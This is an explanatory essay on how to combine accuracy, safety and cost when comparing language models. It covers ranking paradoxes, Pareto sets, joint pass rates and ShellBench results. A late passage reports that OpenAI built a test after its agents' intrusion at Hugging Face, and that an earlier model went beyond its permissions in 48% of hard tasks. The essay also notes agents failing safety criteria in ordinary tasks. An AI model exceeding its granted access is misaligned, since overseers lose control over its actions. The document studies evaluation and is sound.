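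The office could instead set an exchange rate based on the time its advisers spend correcting errors. If an adviser needs ten minutes to correct a bad letter, one extra error in every 100 letters adds 600 seconds of work, or 6 seconds per letter. A model that is one percentage point more accurate is then worth up to 6 seconds of extra waiting per letter. This works only for errors that the adviser catches, since the harm of sending a tenant to court with the wrong date is much harder to express in seconds.

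### Why other models and tests can change the order

Some benchmarks avoid conversion by using only the order of the models on each test. HELM, for example, ranks models by how often they beat the others. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares such benchmarks to elections in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates.

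Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests and three models, here called P, Q and R. A fourth model, S, then joins.

| Number of tests | Order before | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

A model gets one win each time it ranks above another model on a test. Models P and Q start with 10 wins each. When model S is added, Q beats it on all nine tests and P beats it on six, so Q leads P by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of P and Q is the same as before on every test.

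A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 shows that a cleverer way of counting can't remove the problem entirely. With at least three tests and three models, no rule based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- If every test puts one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- No single test always decides the result.
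- The order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two.

The theorem does not apply to averages of scores, because they use more than rankings, but averages depend on how far each test spreads the models out. In the office's example, if someone replaced half the stored answers in the second test with random ones, B would still beat A on that test, but its lead would shrink from 0.14 to about 0.07. A's lead on correctness is 0.10, so equal weights would now put A first. Zhang and Hardt made changes like this to seven benchmarks that average scores, and added or removed models in eleven that use rankings. The more differently a benchmark's tests ranked the models, the more easily these irrelevant changes altered the final ranking. This is a problem for combining correctness with other qualities, since the reason to add those qualities is that they rank models differently.

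Counting majorities does not always produce a consistent order. In the example with P, Q and R, the majorities form a circle, because P beats Q on six tests, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated each measure as a voter and found such circles in HELM's results for MMLU. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The researchers searched through combinations of models and measures and found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

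Circles are less common than that figure suggests. Majorities gave a consistent order for 81% of 83 sets of models with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, and for all 83 with three measures of accuracy. Where there is no consistent order, Gordienko and colleagues first look for a model that beats every other. If there isn't one, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and let the user choose from that group. This procedure narrowed the choice on all but one of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks.

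Choosing the model that wins on a majority of measures still leaves out the size of each difference, so the winner can be a model that hardly any user would choose. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 because it was 0.08 seconds faster and its answers were a fraction of a character shorter on average, even though it answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 65%.

### Models that no other model beats

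The fourth method discards a model only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Economists call the remaining models the Pareto set. The method needs no weights or conversion, and nobody choosing by these measures has a reason to pick a discarded model. If the measures stay fixed, adding a poor model doesn't change which of the others are kept.

The method often leaves too many models. A, B and C all remain on the office's list, so the office still has to choose among them. Including C is useful because it was the only model to meet the office's first pair of minimums, but it can never win a weighted total, since either A or B beats it at every weight.

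The set of models that no other model beats on every measure also tends to grow with each new measure. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, gives pass rates and estimated costs for 19 models. Eight models are in the set on those two measures, and eleven are in it when the share of attempts that fail a safety check is added. With ten unrelated measures, the chance that one particular model beats another on all ten is 1 in 1,024, so a buyer comparing 20 models would usually eliminate none.

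A model can also stay in the set because of a trivial advantage. GPT-6.2 Sol remains because it costs about 18 cents per attempt, compared with 19 for GPT-6.1 Sol, even though it passes 54.7% of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol passes 61.4%. Treating differences within the margin of error as ties would remove some of these cases.

### Requirements that must hold in the same answer

All four methods start from separate averages, which don't determine the joint pass rate, the share of outputs that meet every requirement at once. Suppose 90 of a model's 100 letters are correct and 90 are safe to send. The joint pass rate could be anywhere from 80%, if no letter is both incorrect and unsafe, to 90%, if the ten incorrect letters are also the ten unsafe ones. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, it would be 81%.

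In general, if the separate pass rates are *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the joint pass rate is at most the smallest of them and at least

$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (1 - p_i)$$

or zero if that is negative. With five requirements at 90% each, the lower limit is 50% and the upper limit is 90%. Unrelated failures would give 59%. A buyer who sees five scores of 90% could easily miss that half the answers might be unusable.

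These limits hold only if all the scores describe the same outputs, and benchmarks run side by side usually score different ones. For instance, CyberSecEval measures refusals on requests for help with cyberattacks, while a legal benchmark measures correctness on legal questions. No output gets both scores, and a model that is safe in 90% of its answers about hacking may be safe in more or fewer of its answers to legal questions. To find the joint pass rate, an evaluator has to score each output on every measure.

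Refusals can push the joint rate towards its lower limit. A refusal usually counts as safe but not as correct. If a model refuses many requests and answers most of the others correctly but unsafely, its incorrect responses and its unsafe responses occur on different requests.

### ShellBench and safety in ordinary tasks

ShellBench scores success and safety in the same attempt. Koc (2026) announced it in November in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, writing for the OpenClaw Foundation, which makes one of the programs ShellBench tests. The 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. Each gives an agent a short request and a folder of emails, receipts, calendars and other files, some of them outdated or contradictory. Ninety tasks have rubrics, with 340 correctness criteria and 381 safety criteria in total, and an attempt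 passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Code checks attempts at the other ten.

The best of the first twelve models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. According to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026), 15.7% of all attempts failed at least one safety criterion. In the results Koc and colleagues published for 19 models in December, this figure was 17.1%. It rose because the seven added models failed safety criteria in about 19% of their attempts, not because the original models had become less safe.

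The December results cover 84,600 attempts, of which all but 11 have a clear result:

| | Met every safety criterion | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Met every correctness criterion | 36,301 (42.9%) | 4,560 (5.4%) |
| Failed at least one | 33,858 (40.0%) | 9,870 (11.7%) |

Reported separately, the pass rates would have been 48% for correctness and 83% for safety. From those figures alone, the share of attempts that passed both could be anywhere from 31% to 48%. The actual share was 43%, slightly above the 40% expected if correctness and safety were unrelated. Correct attempts were safe more often than incorrect ones, but about one in nine correct attempts still failed a safety criterion.

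Scoring both together changes the order of the models. The first column of figures below is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct | Correct attempts that failed on safety | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 68% | 13.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 6.5% | 62.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66% | 6.8% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 51% | 7.1% | 47.4% |

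Gemini 4 Carbon would have ranked first by a narrow margin on correctness alone. It ranked fifth overall because its correct attempts failed on safety about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra's. A buyer who saw only the correctness scores would not have known about these safety failures.

A strict joint score has drawbacks. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for dinner and name the files behind its decision. It chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220, and in 518 cases the only fault was failing to name the files. Most of those answers would satisfy a user who only wanted a restaurant. A strict joint score also treats minor and serious faults alike. In another task, 76% of attempts failed a criterion about collecting a child from school, but an answer could fail by not mentioning the pickup. Koc and colleagues state that their criteria don't measure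 how severe or likely any real harm would be.

Requiring an answer to meet every criterion also makes it more likely that a grading error will fail a correct answer. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that an answer met, a perfect answer to a task with eight criteria would pass only 85% of the time. ShellBench's judge is GPT-6.1 Sol, also one of the models tested. Its decisions matched those of human graders in 89.9% of 278 cases, but the human graders confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures it found in the sample. The true rate of safety failures may therefore be well below the reported 17%, though 17 cases are too few to estimate how far below.

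Correctness can also be measured over repeated attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks but all three on only 48.8%, counting each combination of settings separately. The second figure is more useful to someone who gives an agent the same job every week.

Other evaluators have begun to look for harm in ordinary work. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), from the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore, tested whether agents leak sensitive information during 12 realistic tasks with no attacker. Tests built around attackers would miss these leaks.

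### Fitting the measures to the application

ShellBench's safety criteria differ from task to task because a harmful mistake in an invoice is very different from one in a travel plan. Two proposals from autumn 2026 apply the same reasoning to the choice of measures.

In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) at the software company EPAM build a small but complete version of each application that matters to the company, such as a chatbot that answers from a set of documents. Each application has its own data, scoring program and list of qualities to measure. A chatbot's list includes citations, for example, while an agent's includes the changes it makes to other systems. The results form a profile of each model. The software blocks comparisons between numbers from different conditions, and it can identify which models are unbeaten on the qualities the user selects.

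One application that Grynets and colleagues describe moves code from an Oracle database to PostgreSQL, another database system. In a check against a real Oracle database, only 108 of 216 units of code were demonstrably correct, fewer than the system had reported. Results also did not carry over between similar uses. One change of settings improved a model's recognition of what users wanted by 4.6 points in one installation, lowered it by 3.4 in another and made no difference in a third. If the same change can help one customer and hurt another within one type of application, a general leaderboard is a weak guide to how well a model will work for either customer. The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary, and some comparisons rest on single runs.

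In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) assess every system on the same eight qualities: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. They use tests suited to the type of system and convert each result to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). They mark a quality that nobody could test as "not applicable", so it doesn't count as a failure.

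Their framework combines three of the four methods. The main result is a table of eight bands. Anyone who needs a total score has to declare and justify the weights before scoring, so an evaluator who prefers model A can't decide afterwards to give correctness a weight of 0.7. A few minimums override everything else. For instance, a system that takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases gets 0 for safety, however well it does on other safety tests.

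A system with a rate of 19% escapes the override, a usual weakness of minimums, and for many uses even 5% would be far too high. Raza and colleagues have not yet tested the framework on real deployments. Evaluators are less likely to forget a quality if they use the fixed list, and EPAM's method helps them avoid measuring one in the wrong setting. A small office could use both by going through the eight headings once, crossing out those that don't matter to it, and testing the rest on its own letters.

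### What OpenAI reported beside capability

Developers can publish a measure of behaviour with a new model's scores. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar game-like puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test). It also reports results from a test that OpenAI built after its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, which checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the finished product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

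This result is useful, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour, in a test that OpenAI designed. On ShellBench, the same model failed a safety criterion in 9.4% of attempts. The two figures are compatible, because a model can stay within its permissions and still recommend paying an invoice twice. A good score on one safety test is therefore weak evidence that a model will score well on another.

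ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an outside report, adds the cost and test conditions for one of the capability scores. The model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with ARC Prize's standard software, and 99.9% at $19,000 with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. A customer whose own software doesn't do this may get results closer to the lower score. One announcement can't show what laboratories do in general, but a buyer can ask any developer what else it measured, on which tasks, and with what software.

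### The case against large suites

Large suites that measure many things are expensive to run. At the listed prices, the models' work for ShellBench's December results cost roughly $24,000, before grading. Grading can cost more than the work itself, as in one of EPAM's tests, where the judge models cost more than twice as much as converting the code. As with DecodingTrust, such costs discourage evaluators from repeating a suite for each new model.

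Much of this spending produces redundant information. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which compares 16 AI systems on more than 50 benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounts for 67.1% of the variation in benchmark scores. Within most benchmarks, a few tasks chosen after seeing the results rank the systems much as the full set does. Developers of large suites therefore learn little by adding tests that agree with the existing ones, but Zhang and Hardt found that adding tests that disagree makes any overall ranking less stable.

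A long list of scores can also look complete when it leaves out naturalness and speed, as those of CyberSecEval and DecodingTrust do. A manager who sees forty scores is less likely to ask what is missing than one who sees three. Many scores go unused, and a test isn't worth paying for if no possible result would change the decision. An office with five advisers, for example, has no use for a throughput record or a measure of a model's knowledge of chemistry.

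Large suites can reveal problems a buyer wasn't looking for, such as the fall in privacy scores in the aiXamine results. But researchers can find such problems once and publish them, so the office doesn't have to repeat the search. Its advisers can instead check 100 letters from each shortlisted model, marking each letter for the law, the facts, the tone and any private details that shouldn't be there. If 80 letters from one model pass on every point, the model's true joint pass rate is probably between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to reject a bad model but not to separate two good ones.
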